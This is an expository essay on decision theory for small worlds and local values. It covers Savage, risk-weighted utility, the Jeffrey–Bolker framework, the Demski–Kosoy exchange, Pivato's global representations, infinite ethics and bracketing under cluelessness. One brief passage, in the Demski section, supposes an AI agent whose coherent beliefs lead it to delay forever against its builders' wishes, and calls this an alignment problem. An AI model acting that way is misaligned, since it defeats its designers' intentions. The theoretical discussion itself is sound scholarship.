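Suppose a ticket gives Jones the convertible if the summer is sunny and nothing otherwise. Sun and rain are equally likely. The car is worth 6 more than nothing in a sunny summer and 2 more in a wet one, an average of 4. The ticket is really worth 0.5 × 6 = 3, but multiplying the correct probability by the correct average gives only 0.5 × 4 = 2. Jones himself will value the ticket at 3, so an observer who knows the average will conclude that he thinks sunshine 75 per cent likely. Savage's general formula for this apparent probability is

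Q(B) = P(B) × E(f − g | B) / E(f − g)

Jones's choices need not look odd. Savage gave a continuous example of the same kind, in which every postulate holds and Q still differs from P. The mistake appears only when the prize changes. Suppose a cash prize is worth 4 whatever the weather, but is paid only if the summer is sunny. Its value is 2, whereas the apparent probability of 75 per cent would give 3.

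The condition seemed to Savage "incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously". If the postulates hold, it is enough to find two prizes of different value, each with the same utility in every grand-world state. But a conversation with Francesco Brambilla forced Savage to admit that recognising such a prize requires knowing how every possible state would affect its value. He thought there was little danger of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm, though he considered the lack of a usable test "ground for caution". According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Savage later told the economist Robert Aumann that the discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of a difficulty in his theory, which assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state.

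He did describe one case in which the condition seems safe. The numbers drawn from a lottery drum affect an ordinary person's life only through the prizes, so they are statistically independent of everything that makes a car or $1,000 worth having. A region would likewise qualify if what happens inside it carried no information about the outside facts that affect the value of its contents. A drawer containing a left glove would not qualify if that glove tends to go missing along with the right one, which is kept outside the drawer.

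### What makes a small world adequate

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains Savage's caution by noting that his postulates require consistent choices but not accurate beliefs. On Binmore's account, a person makes their beliefs consistent by imagining each future course of events, asking what their gut feeling would then be, and adjusting the answers until they agree. A person can finish this task only in a small world. In a larger one, an unforeseen event may give them good reason to rethink which possibilities are likely rather than just update their old probabilities.

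Savage used the phrase "utterly ridiculous" to describe planning an entire life in detail, though Binmore reads it as a judgement on using the theory outside small worlds. Savage went on to defend the grand decision as the theory's proper subject. Still, Binmore is right that Savage expected people to apply the theory by artificially confining their attention. Savage said he could give no general rule for where to confine it, and that the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience.

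Being small in Binmore's sense is different from being small in space. A chessboard fits on a table and nothing outside it affects the rules, yet Savage thought nobody could plan a whole game in advance. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) defines smallness relative to the agent, by comparing the number of possible states with a measure of the agent's cognitive ability. By this standard, drawing a boundary around a region doesn't help an agent that still can't cope with what is inside.

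The statistician Glenn Shafer goes further than Binmore. In *Savage Revisited* (1986), he argues that people construct their small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences they use in them. On his account, analysing a decision by expected utility means arguing that it resembles a gambler's decision in a game of pure chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. This reading is the most favourable to valuing a region in its own right. If people have no ranking of complete histories until they construct one, there is nothing for the utilities of a small world to summarise, and nothing to compare them with when applying Savage's condition. However, if someone constructs one small world for the house and another for the neighbourhood, there is no guarantee that the two will agree.

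Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, keep the grand world and ask when a person can safely be unaware of most of it. Their example of a choice is whether to insure a house in Houston against floods, and their example of an event is a severe hurricane that comes ashore at Galveston. Let uᵣ be the utility of the things the person considers and uₒ the utility of everything else. The person's best choice in the small world is also part of the best overall plan if total utility is

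U = uᵣ + uₒ + k × uᵣ × uₒ

and the events the person considers are independent of the ones they overlook. The constant k must keep 1 + k × uᵣ and 1 + k × uₒ positive, which prevents the outside from reversing the ranking inside, as it does with the glove and the £3. If k is zero, utility is a plain sum and the events need not be independent.

The formula works because 1 + k × U is the product of 1 + k × uᵣ and 1 + k × uₒ. When the events are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so the person can maximise one factor while ignoring the other. Grant and Quiggin give the example of a person whose utility for an amount of money c is 1 − e^(−αc), where a higher α means a stronger dislike of risk. The homeowner can then decide about insurance without considering unrelated investments. But if the hurricane would also ruin the homeowner's business, the events are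 no longer independent, and the homeowner would undervalue insurance by considering only the small world. The formula also assumes that the person's decisions inside the small world don't affect what happens outside it.

Grant and Quiggin show that if these conditions hold each time the person becomes aware of something new, the person will never come to see an earlier decision as a mistake, except because of information that arrived later. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), by contrast, calls it "a fact of life" that thinking of more considerations can change a decision, and proposes that people start with a small world and enlarge it as they deliberate. For a region, that would mean moving the boundary whenever something outside it turned out to matter.

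### Coarse descriptions and attitudes to risk

An agent that works with coarse descriptions needs a rule for combining values that doesn't give different answers at different levels of detail. Expected utility has this property, as Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, explain with a gamble that has three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 2. Its expected utility is 1. Now merge the two lower outcomes into one, with a probability of 2/3 and their average utility of 1/2:

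2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1

The answer is the same for this and any other merging, as long as each merged outcome gets the right average, which someone still has to know.

Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which gives less weight to benefits that are uncertain, behaves differently. With r(p) = p², the original gamble is worth

0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9

The two lower outcomes taken alone, each with a probability of one half, have a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² × 1 = 1/4. Merging them gives

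1/4 + (1/3)² × (2 − 1/4) = 4/9

Merging outcomes changes how the risk is spread, and the theory is designed to be sensitive to that spread. Buchak accepts that the theory applies only to final outcomes, which specify everything the agent cares about.

Thoma and Weisberg argue that this undermines the theory's best-known success. In another version of Allais's choices, most people prefer a certain $1 million (A) to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing (B). Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million (C) to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million (D). With utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, Buchak's theory is consistent with both preferences. But a person with $1 million can still fall ill or lose the money. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced each prize with a bell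 curve centred on its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Option | Value with three outcomes | Value with uncertain lives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.887 |
| B | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| C | 0.020 | −0.073 |
| D | 0.012 | −0.079 |

The theory now favours B over A, as if the agent had stopped minding the risk. Thoma and Weisberg tried other powers of p, but none restored both preferences. A standard deviation of 0.1 allows both, but it describes someone almost perfectly certain that bad luck will not cancel out the benefit of the million. They concede that other risk functions, or a more realistic model of a life, might do better.

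One possible defence is that the agent decides where outcomes end. The philosopher Edward McClennen held that wherever agents set their horizons, the outcomes there are "black boxes whose contents, being undescribed, are evaluatively irrelevant". This suits someone who values a region in its own right, because they have nothing beyond its edge to average over. Thoma and Weisberg reply that the same person will care about the contents in other decisions, such as how much interest a prize of one million can earn. An agent that always used one fixed region could avoid this objection, but people move between small worlds all the time. An expected utility maximiser can do so without contradiction if it has the right averages, but even the right averages don't guarantee consistency for a risk-weighted agent.

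## The case for doing without complete histories

Savage defined each consequence in a small world as a gamble on how the rest of life would go, so his small worlds always depended on a grand world. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory that doesn't need a grand world. Its agents value propositions, such as "the train is late", and for any proposition there may be a more detailed one. If there are no complete histories to rank, an agent that values partial descriptions isn't approximating a ranking of anything larger.

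### The Jeffrey–Bolker framework

The framework starts with a collection of propositions. If A and B belong to it, so do "A and B", "A or B" and "not A". The agent gives each proposition it considers possible a probability and a desirability. These have to satisfy Jeffrey's averaging rule, under which a proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the cases it divides into, weighted by how likely each case is if the proposition is true.

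For example, a commuter thinks that the train she might take has a 25 per cent chance of being late. A punctual train has a desirability of 10 and a late one has a desirability of 2, so taking the train is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. She can also divide the late journeys into those where she sits and those where she stands. If these are equally likely and are worth 3 and 1, the average is still 2. If she realises that she could work in a seat, and this raises the value of sitting to 5, a late train is worth 3 and taking the train is worth 8.25.

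In a theory based on complete histories, the value of taking the train would have to come from the values of the histories in which she takes it. Here the rule only requires her numbers to agree. If she is more confident that the journey is worth 8 than about the value of a seat, she may adjust the value of the seat rather than that of the journey.

Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms also assume that every possible proposition divides into more specific possible ones. A world would be a proposition too specific to divide further, so the axioms imply that no proposition is a world. We could still define a world as a complete and consistent set of answers to the agent's questions, but the agent would never have to consult one.

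An agent can value the proposition "the hall is warm" without describing anything outside the hall. But its desirability still depends on what the agent believes about the rest of the world. Under the averaging rule, for example, having the left glove in the drawer becomes more desirable after good news about the right glove at the office. A proposition can also concern all of space and time, as "nobody ever dies of cancer" does. Doing without complete histories is therefore different from confining a goal to a region.

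### Demski's case against utility over worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski uses the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to argue against a view he calls "reductive utility". On this view, an agent has beliefs about the possible physical configurations of the universe, and its utility function assigns each configuration a number that a computer program could compute. Demski acknowledges that he might be attacking a straw man, though he thinks many people make at least some of these assumptions.

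Demski's first objection concerns ontology, meaning the kinds of things that an agent takes the world to contain. If the universe consists of quarks and someone cares about beauty, their utility function needs a procedure for finding beauty in an arrangement of quarks. If physicists later decide that the universe consists of something else, the procedure no longer works. He prefers to begin with whatever the agent can think about, which gives tables and chairs the same standing as quarks.

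He also objects to the requirement that a program be able to compute utility. Such a program would take a history and a margin of error, print a number within that margin of the true utility, and stop. It could read only a finite part of the history before stopping. Demski's example is a button that the agent may push on any day. Pushing it is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. Suppose the program receives a history without any pushes, reads the first 1,000 days and prints −10. It must then also print −10 for a history in which the agent first pushes the button on day 1,001, although that history is worth 10. The same problem arises however many days the program reads before stopping.

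An agent that values propositions needs only a probability for "I will push the button some day". Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it never will, a 25 per cent chance that it will first do so on day 1, a 12.5 per cent chance for day 2, and so on, halving each day. Its expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a push, −6 after two days and about −7.8 after three. It can calculate each of these without examining an infinite history. Since pushing the button is worth 10, the agent will push it immediately.

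The case is harder if the agent gains something by waiting. Demski suggests an approach called logical induction, in which an agent may revise its expectations in any way, provided that nobody can too easily exploit them with a series of bets. He admits that the agent might wait forever while believing every day that it would eventually stop. Its beliefs would be coherent, but the people who built it might strongly object, so Demski counts this as a problem for AI alignment.

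One reader replied that a model with only two outcomes, "pushed" and "never pushed", makes the utility function trivial to compute. Demski answered that the agent sees one day at a time, so its model has to represent days. With the two-outcome model, the agent also needs some other way to find the probability of a push, which is the difficult part.

Confining the goal to a finite period removes the difficulty. If the button matters only for the next 30 days, a program can read 30 entries and stop. The example is therefore a reason to avoid goals about infinite histories, but not a reason to prefer propositions to regions.

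### Kosoy's replies

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed that changing ontologies are a real problem, but thought that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offered at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their desirability. For example, the physician who wanted a patient's humours in balance can assign a high desirability to "The humours are in balance", but the averaging rule doesn't determine what the physician should want after learning that there are no humours.

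Kosoy would keep the utility function and define it over large-scale things. Physics would only be a more detailed model of how those things behave. Someone who cares about people needs a model of what a person is, and can then discover that people are made of atoms without having to revise what they care about.

Demski doubted that human values stay within one such ontology. He imagined someone trying to reconcile the values of classical economics with those of a hippie, which are largely about different things. Combining them might take endless philosophical work, and then a utility function would never have a fixed set of things to cover. Kosoy saw no reason why a mathematical theory of rationality should reconcile them. She would treat people's preferences as changing over time and have an AI system learn how they change.

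Kosoy's proposal works well for the discovery that people are made of atoms, because the concept of a person still applies afterwards. It works less well for humours, where someone has to choose a replacement for the concept and neither framework specifies which one.

Her objection to the computability argument is more technical. Suppose someone chooses a computer program at random by tossing a coin for each bit of its code, and the agent pushes the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can compute the probability of a push within the first n days by running the possible programs for n steps. But the probability that the agent ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program halts. This is Chaitin's constant, Ω, which no program can compute. The agent's expected utility is 10 × Ω − 10 × (1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, so the agent can't compute that either.

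Demski suggested a possible solution in reply to another reader. Probability theory normally requires the chance that something ever happens to equal the sum of the chances that it first happens on each day, a rule called countable additivity. Demski would relax this rule because an agent can't enforce one that involves infinitely many of its beliefs. The agent could then assign a probability of 1 to an eventual push without contradicting any of its beliefs about particular days. This makes the calculation easy, but the agent would remain certain of a push however long it had waited, even though the random program might never halt.

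Kosoy also considers goals like this one strange and poorly motivated, partly because they may leave an agent with no best policy. Suppose that pushing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pushing it is worth −10. Each day is better than the one before, but an agent that always waits for a better day never pushes the button and gets the worst result. Demski accepted that there may be no best policy and proposed limiting how much the agent loses through its mistakes. He wanted a theory of rational preference to be as broad as possible, so that it wouldn't exclude preferences people actually have.

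Kosoy's random program shows that replacing worlds with propositions does not by itself make values computable. But the example doesn't support reductive utility, because the utility function over complete histories is also uncomputable in it. Kosoy avoids the problem by excluding goals like the one in the example.

### Utility over computations

Kosoy's own answer to the ontology problem came later, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, written with Appel. The paper describes agents whose hypotheses cover both physical states and the results of computations. Different hypotheses can describe the physical world in different terms. A mathematical step called the bridge transform determines which computations the physical universe runs, and the agent's utility depends on those computations. An agent can therefore replace its theory of physics without having to replace its utility function.

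*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains what it means for the universe to run a computation. Let γ be a list of answers to all the computations the agent cares about, and let α be the set of lists consistent with what happens physically. If every list in α gives 63 as the answer to 7 × 9, then something in the universe depends on that answer. Someone may have entered 7 × 9 into a calculator, or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. The agent's loss (negative utility) is a function of γ and α.

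The collection of computations can be finite, and in toy examples it may include only the agent's own responses to various inputs. But a computation counts the same whether it runs in a nearby brain or a distant supercomputer. These agents' goals may therefore depend on only a few variables, yet no region of space contains everything that could affect them.

The original theory also had a serious limitation. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst case. In Kosoy and Appel's version, this set always included the possibility that the universe runs every computation. If an agent wanted to prevent a computation that amounted to someone's suffering, then in the worst case the computation would run no matter what the agent did. This follows from what Kosoy and Appel called the monotonicity principle, which Kosoy named as the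 main caveat to her solution. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle with a new bridge transform, which starts from the possibilities that involve no more computation than the hypothesis requires. This strengthens Kosoy's case that an agent can change its ontology and keep a utility function.

Demski continued in the other direction with another essay, *Radical Probabilism*, in August 2020. He credits the main insights of both essays to Jeffrey, who had them several decades earlier.

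### Where local values come from

A reader of Demski's first essay pointed out that people often choose without working out how everything will end. A company manager might compare a cost with a benefit using a rough value for each, without predicting the company's eventual profits. Demski replied that programs such as AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go player, also use rough values for unfinished positions, but learn them from feedback. For a Go program, the feedback comes from finished games, so someone must still be able to evaluate a complete outcome.

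Demski instead proposes an internal market in which simple traders buy and sell shares in the agent's utility. Even if the shares never pay out, they can still have a price, as collectors' items do, and the traders' bets push the prices of different propositions towards consistency. The agent then doesn't need a complete outcome to learn from. But if no feedback ever arrives, consistency is the only check on the agent's values, and it becomes important to know how consistent a rational agent must be.

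### Pivato's employee and doctor

In *Global subjective expected utility representations*, the economist Marcus Pivato (2025) gives an example of preferences that agree wherever they overlap but do not form a single ranking. A company will transfer an employee to one of three divisions, each holding annual reviews during a different part of the year. She wants her review as late as possible in whichever division she joins.

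| Division | Her ranking, from worst to best |
|---|---|
| 1 | January, February, March, April, May, June |
| 2 | May, June, July, August, September, October |
| 3 | September, October, November, December, January, February |

Divisions 1 and 2 both include May and June, and she prefers June to May in both. Her preferences also agree where the other two pairs of divisions overlap. But she prefers May to January in Division 1, September to May in Division 2, and January to September in Division 3. These three preferences form a cycle, so no ranking of all twelve months can satisfy them all.

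Beliefs can fail to combine in a similar way. Pivato's doctor treats patients with diseases in three organ systems. The first system can have disease a or b, the second c or d, and the third e or f. Some patients have diseases in two systems, but diseases in all three are immediately fatal, so the doctor never sees such a patient. Each disease has a probability of one half within its system. For patients with diseases in the first two systems, the doctor's probabilities are:

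| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The tables for the other two pairs of systems have the same pattern. If a, c and e are "type 0" and b, d and f are "type 1", each table gives a probability of 0.8 that the two diseases are of different types.

No joint distribution over all three systems fits these tables. With three diseases and only two types, at least two diseases must share a type, so at most two of the three pairs can be mismatched. The average number of mismatches therefore can't exceed 2, but the tables imply an average of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Pivato proves the same result by showing that each of the eight possible combinations has a probability of at most 0.1, so their probabilities sum to at most 0.8 instead of the required 1.

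### What Pivato's theorem requires

Pivato thinks it is "needlessly profligate" to require one grand model. That would force the doctor to have beliefs about combinations that no patient presents, and the employee to compare months that no division offers together. An observer could never learn these extra beliefs and preferences from the doctor's or the employee's choices. Pivato also questions whether even an ideally rational agent needs to have them.

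His own, weaker standard requires a "global representation", which has one set of beliefs for each source of uncertainty and one utility function for each menu of outcomes. Together, the beliefs and utility functions must account for the agent's preferences in every combination of source and menu. They must also match wherever sources or menus are linked, such as when one menu contains another, though linked utility functions may use different scales and zero points.

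By this standard, both the employee and the doctor have a global representation. The employee's six months in each division can have utilities of 1 to 6. May and June are then 5 and 6 in Division 1 but 1 and 2 in Division 2, so adding 4 to Division 2's utilities makes them match. Division 3 can be matched to Division 2 in the same way. But if Division 1's scale is extended through all three divisions, January has a utility of 1 in Division 1 and 13 in Division 3. Pivato's definition permits this because it involves comparing linked menus but doesn't require a single scale for all of them.

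His theorem identifies conditions under which a global representation must exist. The agent's preferences have to satisfy four fairly standard axioms:

- Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not reverse the agent's preference between them.
- Small changes in probability do not cause sudden jumps in preference.
- An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
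- Every menu has a best and a worst outcome.

The theorem also requires that the agent be able to consider receiving any outcome for certain, and that a chain of links connect all the sources of uncertainty. The last condition is roughly that any two menus be linked to a third that is at least as rich as both. The doctor's problem satisfies this condition because it has only one menu. The employee's problem satisfies it once the model includes the analogy between divisions, which matches each month in one division with the month four months later in the next division.

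Pivato shows why the condition on menus is needed with an example that works like a coin and a three-way spinner. When the agent bets for one set of prizes, it considers the spinner's three results equally likely. When it bets for another set, it gives the first result a probability of two thirds. A third menu is linked to both, but it offers only bets on the coin, so the disagreement about the spinner never shows up there. The agent has no global representation, because its beliefs about the spinner depend on what it stands to win. This is a much clearer fault than the employee's lack of a yearly ranking.

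In a December 2025 version of the paper, Pivato applies the theory to several kinds of mathematical structure, including bounded distributive lattices. Jeffrey and Bolker's collections of propositions are lattices of this kind, so the theory can also cover agents that don't begin with a set of worlds.

### When local values have to agree

The doctor's beliefs could all be correct, because the three tables describe different groups of patients. If the tables instead all described one patient who had a disease in every system, a bookmaker could sell the doctor three 80p bets, each paying £1 if a different pair of diseases is mismatched. The doctor would pay £2.40 and could never win more than £2.

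Overlapping regions of one world are like the single patient. Quantum theory aside, the kitchen, the hall and the study all have definite contents at the same time, even if nobody ever sees more than two of the rooms together. So if beliefs about the three pairs of rooms don't fit any joint distribution over all three rooms, at least one of those beliefs is wrong.

Preferences are less constrained, because there may be no fact for them to match. The employee joins only one division, so she never has to complete the cycle. If the company moved her repeatedly and let her keep her month, she might pay to exchange January for May, then May for September, then September for January, and end up back at January with less money. The cycle also depends on how Pivato describes the outcomes. January comes after December in Division 3, so an analyst could call it "next January" and rank all the reviews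 by date. Schwarz recommends this kind of redescription.

Redescription doesn't always help. Suppose an agent judges a house two rooms at a time. When it considers the kitchen and hall, it values £1 spent on the kitchen as much as £2 on the hall. When it considers the hall and study, it values £1 spent on the hall as much as £2 on the study. But when it considers the study and kitchen, it values £1 spent on the study as much as £2 on the kitchen. In all three cases, it thinks spending more on any room is better.

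A builder could offer to swap £8 of work on the kitchen for £4 of work on the study, then that for £2 on the hall, and finally that for £1 on the kitchen. The agent would consider each exchange fair, but the builder would keep £7. Because the agent can move money among all three rooms, it needs a single ranking for all three. That ranking has to cover everything the agent trades off, which in this case is all within the house.

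## The case for setting distant consequences aside

An impartial agent gives a benefit the same weight wherever and whenever it occurs. It might still base a decision on one region if considering the rest of the world would not help it choose. This could happen because the universe contains so much value that no act changes the total, or because the agent knows too little about an act's distant effects to say whether they are good or bad.

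### Sums over an infinite universe

*Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011) starts from cosmological evidence that the universe is probably infinite. If so, it probably contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. A human act can add or remove only a finite amount of happiness, which leaves an infinite total unchanged. A theory that judges acts by the total would therefore rate ending world hunger no higher than causing a famine. Bostrom calls this result infinitarian paralysis.

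One remedy is to give distant benefits less weight. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought nobody would accept this for distance in space, since it would mean caring less about the effects of our acts "at some rate n percent per yard". Bostrom adds that it might not work, because value could grow with distance faster than the discount shrinks it. The only discount certain to work would give zero weight to everything beyond some distance, which would create an "ethics-free zone".

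### Comparing worlds by expanding regions

Bostrom also discusses a method from the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, who compare finite regions instead of totals. Let V_R(w) be the value that world w contains inside a finite region R. World w is better than world w′ if any finite region can be enlarged to a finite region R* such that

V_R(w) > V_R(w′) for every finite region R that contains R*

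*Infinite aggregation* (Wilkinson 2020) gives the example of a rescuer who can save either one person or five others in a universe with infinitely many people. If each survivor counts as 1, the total is infinite whichever choice the rescuer makes. But in any region that includes all six people, the total is higher by 4 if the five are saved, so that outcome is better.

The method can also compare worlds that differ in infinitely many places. In one of Bostrom's examples, the days of an immortal person's life can be worth either 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on, or 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on.

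| Running total after day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life of 3s and 2s | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Life of 4s and 0s | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

The life of 3s and 2s contains more value than the other life over any unbroken stretch of at least four days. The stretch has to be unbroken because someone who counted only the odd days would always prefer the other life. The method therefore needs locations with a natural order, such as times and places.

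People have no such order, and this causes a conflict. Imagine a hotel with infinitely many rooms, in which two of every three guests are happy. The same guests could swap rooms so that only one in every three rooms has a happy guest. Room by room, the first arrangement is never worse and is often better, but no guest is happier in it. Vallentyne (2001), in *Infinity in ethics*, concludes that theories that add up value cannot both respect this kind of dominance and treat infinite reorderings as making no difference.

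Wilkinson favours comparing worlds place by place, because he finds that comparing them person by person leaves too many realistic choices without an answer. He matches places across two possible futures by their distance from events in their shared past, such as the signing of Magna Carta, so "one metre in front of me, one second from now" refers to the same point whatever the agent does. Critics object that this is no longer impartial. Wilkinson can reply that exchanging the values of any finite number of places leaves a world exactly as good as before, and that only rearranging the values of infinitely many places can change the verdict.

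Some pairs of worlds will remain unranked. Wilkinson cites proofs by Zame and Lauwers that nobody can explicitly construct a transitive ranking of all infinite worlds that is indifferent to finite exchanges and ranks a world higher whenever some places improve and none worsen. Relativity adds another problem, because how far away in time an event lies depends on the observer. *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* treats this problem as similarly severe. Bostrom also objects that an uncertain agent needs more than a ranking of worlds. To decide whether to risk a bad world for a chance of a good one, it must know how much better the good one is.

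If two acts lead to worlds that differ only inside one finite region, those worlds differ in value by the same amount over every larger region that contains it. This is the method's most useful result for an agent that wants to decide locally, because the agent can compare the acts within that region and ignore the infinite remainder without any loss. But the agent has to know that the effects of its choice stop at the region's edge.

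### Counting only what one can affect

Bostrom considers the related proposal of counting only the changes an act causes. Suppose an infinite line of people are alternately happy (1) and unhappy (−1), and an agent can raise one person from 1 to 2. The sum along the line is undefined either way, but the change is worth 1, so the agent should make it.

Bostrom first objects that the agent would then have a duty to do good even when this doesn't make the world better. This is true only if "better" means having a larger total. The world does get better by Vallentyne and Kagan's method, because every region that includes the person gains 1.

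His other objections are harder to answer. According to current physics, an agent can affect only its future light cone, the part of space and time that a signal sent now could reach at or below the speed of light. This region probably contains a finite number of lives. But a reasonable agent should give some probability to current physics being wrong and its acts having infinitely many effects. Even a tiny probability of this makes the expected value of the agent's changes undefined, so the paralysis returns.

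The agent could adopt a rule of ignoring everything outside its light cone. Bostrom objects that the agent would then have to ignore effects there even if it came to think them quite likely, which "is surely wrong". The rule also might not help, since in some cosmological models an agent could affect infinitely many places without exceeding the speed of light.

Even the future of humanity may have no defined expected value. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution for its total value in which extreme outcomes, good and bad, are too likely for the probability-weighted sum to settle on any number. Impartial theories that rely on expected value alone would then never rank one real option above another.

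### Cluelessness and the donation case

An agent can also face paralysis in a finite world if it has no good way to estimate the effects of its actions. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen illustrates this with a choice between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation provides insecticidal nets and can save a life for a few thousand dollars, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets seem the better choice, but saving lives may increase the population, which could speed up technological progress or use up natural resources. These later effects could be far larger than the immediate ones.

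Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose that the donor set such effects aside. The donor still cares about the whole world, but bases the decision on the part where the comparison is clear. This differs from the "narrow bracketing" that economists study, in which people make each decision as if it were the only one. It also differs from discounting, because the donor ignores locations where the comparison is unclear, rather than because they are far away.

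Kollin and colleagues represent the donor's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. They argue that a precise number would be arbitrary when evidence is poor and the donor knows they haven't thought of every possibility. One option is better than another if its expected value is at least as high under every probability in the set and higher under at least one. If some probabilities favour one option and some favour the other, the donor is clueless about which is better.

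Value in their model is a sum over locations, which can be people, episodes in people's lives, or regions of space and time. The donation case has three locations: the child the nets would save, the child who would receive a wish, and future generations. The table lists their values in that order.

| Donation | Resources run out | Resources last |
|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria | 10, 0, −100 | 10, 0, 50 |
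| Make-A-Wish | 0, 1, −100 | 0, 1, 50 |

After a donation to Make-A-Wish, the probability that resources run out is 0.3. Its expected value is

0.3 × (1 − 100) + 0.7 × (1 + 50) = 6

After a donation to Against Malaria, the probability p could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. The expected value is

p × (10 − 100) + (1 − p) × (10 + 50) = 60 − 150p

This is 15 if p is 0.3 and −60 if p is 0.8. Against Malaria is better only if p is below 0.36, so the donor is clueless about the total. If the donor sets future generations aside, Against Malaria is worth 10 and Make-A-Wish is worth 1, whatever p is.

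### Two versions of bracketing

Kollin and colleagues offer two rules for what to set aside. Bottom-up bracketing compares the options at each location separately, drops the locations where the comparison is unclear, and adds up the rest. Top-down bracketing looks for groups of locations whose combined value gives a clear comparison, and keeps those that can't grow without the comparison becoming unclear. One option is then preferred to another if it does better in at least one of these groups and worse in none.

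The paper says that both rules set future generations aside and recommend the nets, but its numbers don't quite support this. For future generations alone, Make-A-Wish is worth 5 and Against Malaria is worth 50 − 150p, which ranges from 5 down to −70, so Against Malaria is never better for them and is usually worse. This is a clear comparison by the paper's own definition, so bottom-up bracketing has to include it and gives no verdict. Top-down bracketing gives no verdict either, because the effects on the two children together favour the nets, while the effects on the second child and future generations together favour the wish.

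The example works if p can also be slightly lower, say 0.2. Against Malaria is then worth between −70 and 20 to future generations, which could be better or worse than 5, and both rules favor the nets. Bracketing does not let a donor set the future aside if she thinks the nets might harm it and sees no chance that they would help it.

The two rules give different answers in another of the paper's examples, which we can describe as a choice between two ways of sending aid to three villages. Where the aid goes depends on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

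| Option | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

A is clearly better for the first village. For the second, A is better only if the event's probability is above 2/3, and for the third only if it is below 1/3. Bottom-up bracketing therefore drops the second and third villages and chooses A, although B delivers more aid whatever happens. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if its total is better in every possible state. Top-down bracketing chooses B because B is clearly better for all three villages together, and Kollin and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

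But the top-down rule is also odd, because it can choose one option for each half of a group and the other option for the whole. Suppose a fourth village, like the first, gets 1 from A and 0 from B. The rule chooses A for the first two villages alone and for the last two alone, but it chooses B for all four together, by 20 to 12. Kollin and colleagues think this is justified, because the second and third villages together provide a strong reason that neither provides alone. Still, two people who each look after half of a territory could both follow the rule correctly and together choose the worse option.

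### Cycles and the value pump

Both versions can also rank options in a circle. The paper's example has two locations, and the event's probability can again be anything from 0 to 1.

| Option | First location | Second location if the event happens | Second location if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

A beats B because A is better at the first location, and the second is left out because it is unclear which option is better there. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A, because C is better by at least 8 at the second location and worse by only 2 at the first. The rankings form a circle because different comparisons leave out different locations.

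An agent with such a ranking seems open to exploitation. Suppose it has A, and a trader offers to swap A for A−, a slightly worse version of A. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer B, and if it refuses again, C. The agent foresees that it would take C over A at the last step, so at the step before it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. Its present choice is therefore between A− and B. It ranks A− higher, so it accepts A−, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

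Kollin and colleagues reply that the agent should first discard every plan that is clearly worse when it counts all locations. C has a higher total than A or A− under every probability, so the agent discards plans that end in A or A−. Only B and C remain, and bracketing selects B. The agent avoids the pointless loss but ends up with an option it ranks below A−. Kollin and colleagues accept this because they want clear comparisons of total value to take precedence over bracketing. They are less satisfied with how the method treats information, because it may fail to recommend research that would make an unclear location clear.

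### How to divide the world

Applying either rule requires first dividing the world into locations, and the division can determine the verdict. In the village example, treating the second and third villages as one district makes the comparison there clear, at 20 to 10, so bottom-up bracketing switches from A to B.

The donation case can be reversed in the same way. Suppose the child whom the nets would save lives in the same region as the future generations, and a modeller counts the region's whole history as one location. With p between 0.2 and 0.8, Against Malaria is worth between −60 and 30 in that location, and Make-A-Wish is worth 5. The location is now unclear, so both rules set it aside. That leaves only the wish, so both recommend Make-A-Wish. Kollin and colleagues would avoid this by dividing space and time finely, but any division coarse enough to combine the child with the distant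 future removes the reason to save the child.

Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the paper's authors, had raised a similar worry earlier in 2025. A donor could say that the nets clearly save lives and that their other effects are unclear. The donor could equally pick one possible future with an enormous number of happy people, say that the nets clearly make it less likely, and call everything else unclear. Without a reason to prefer one way of dividing up the effects, bracketing gives little guidance.

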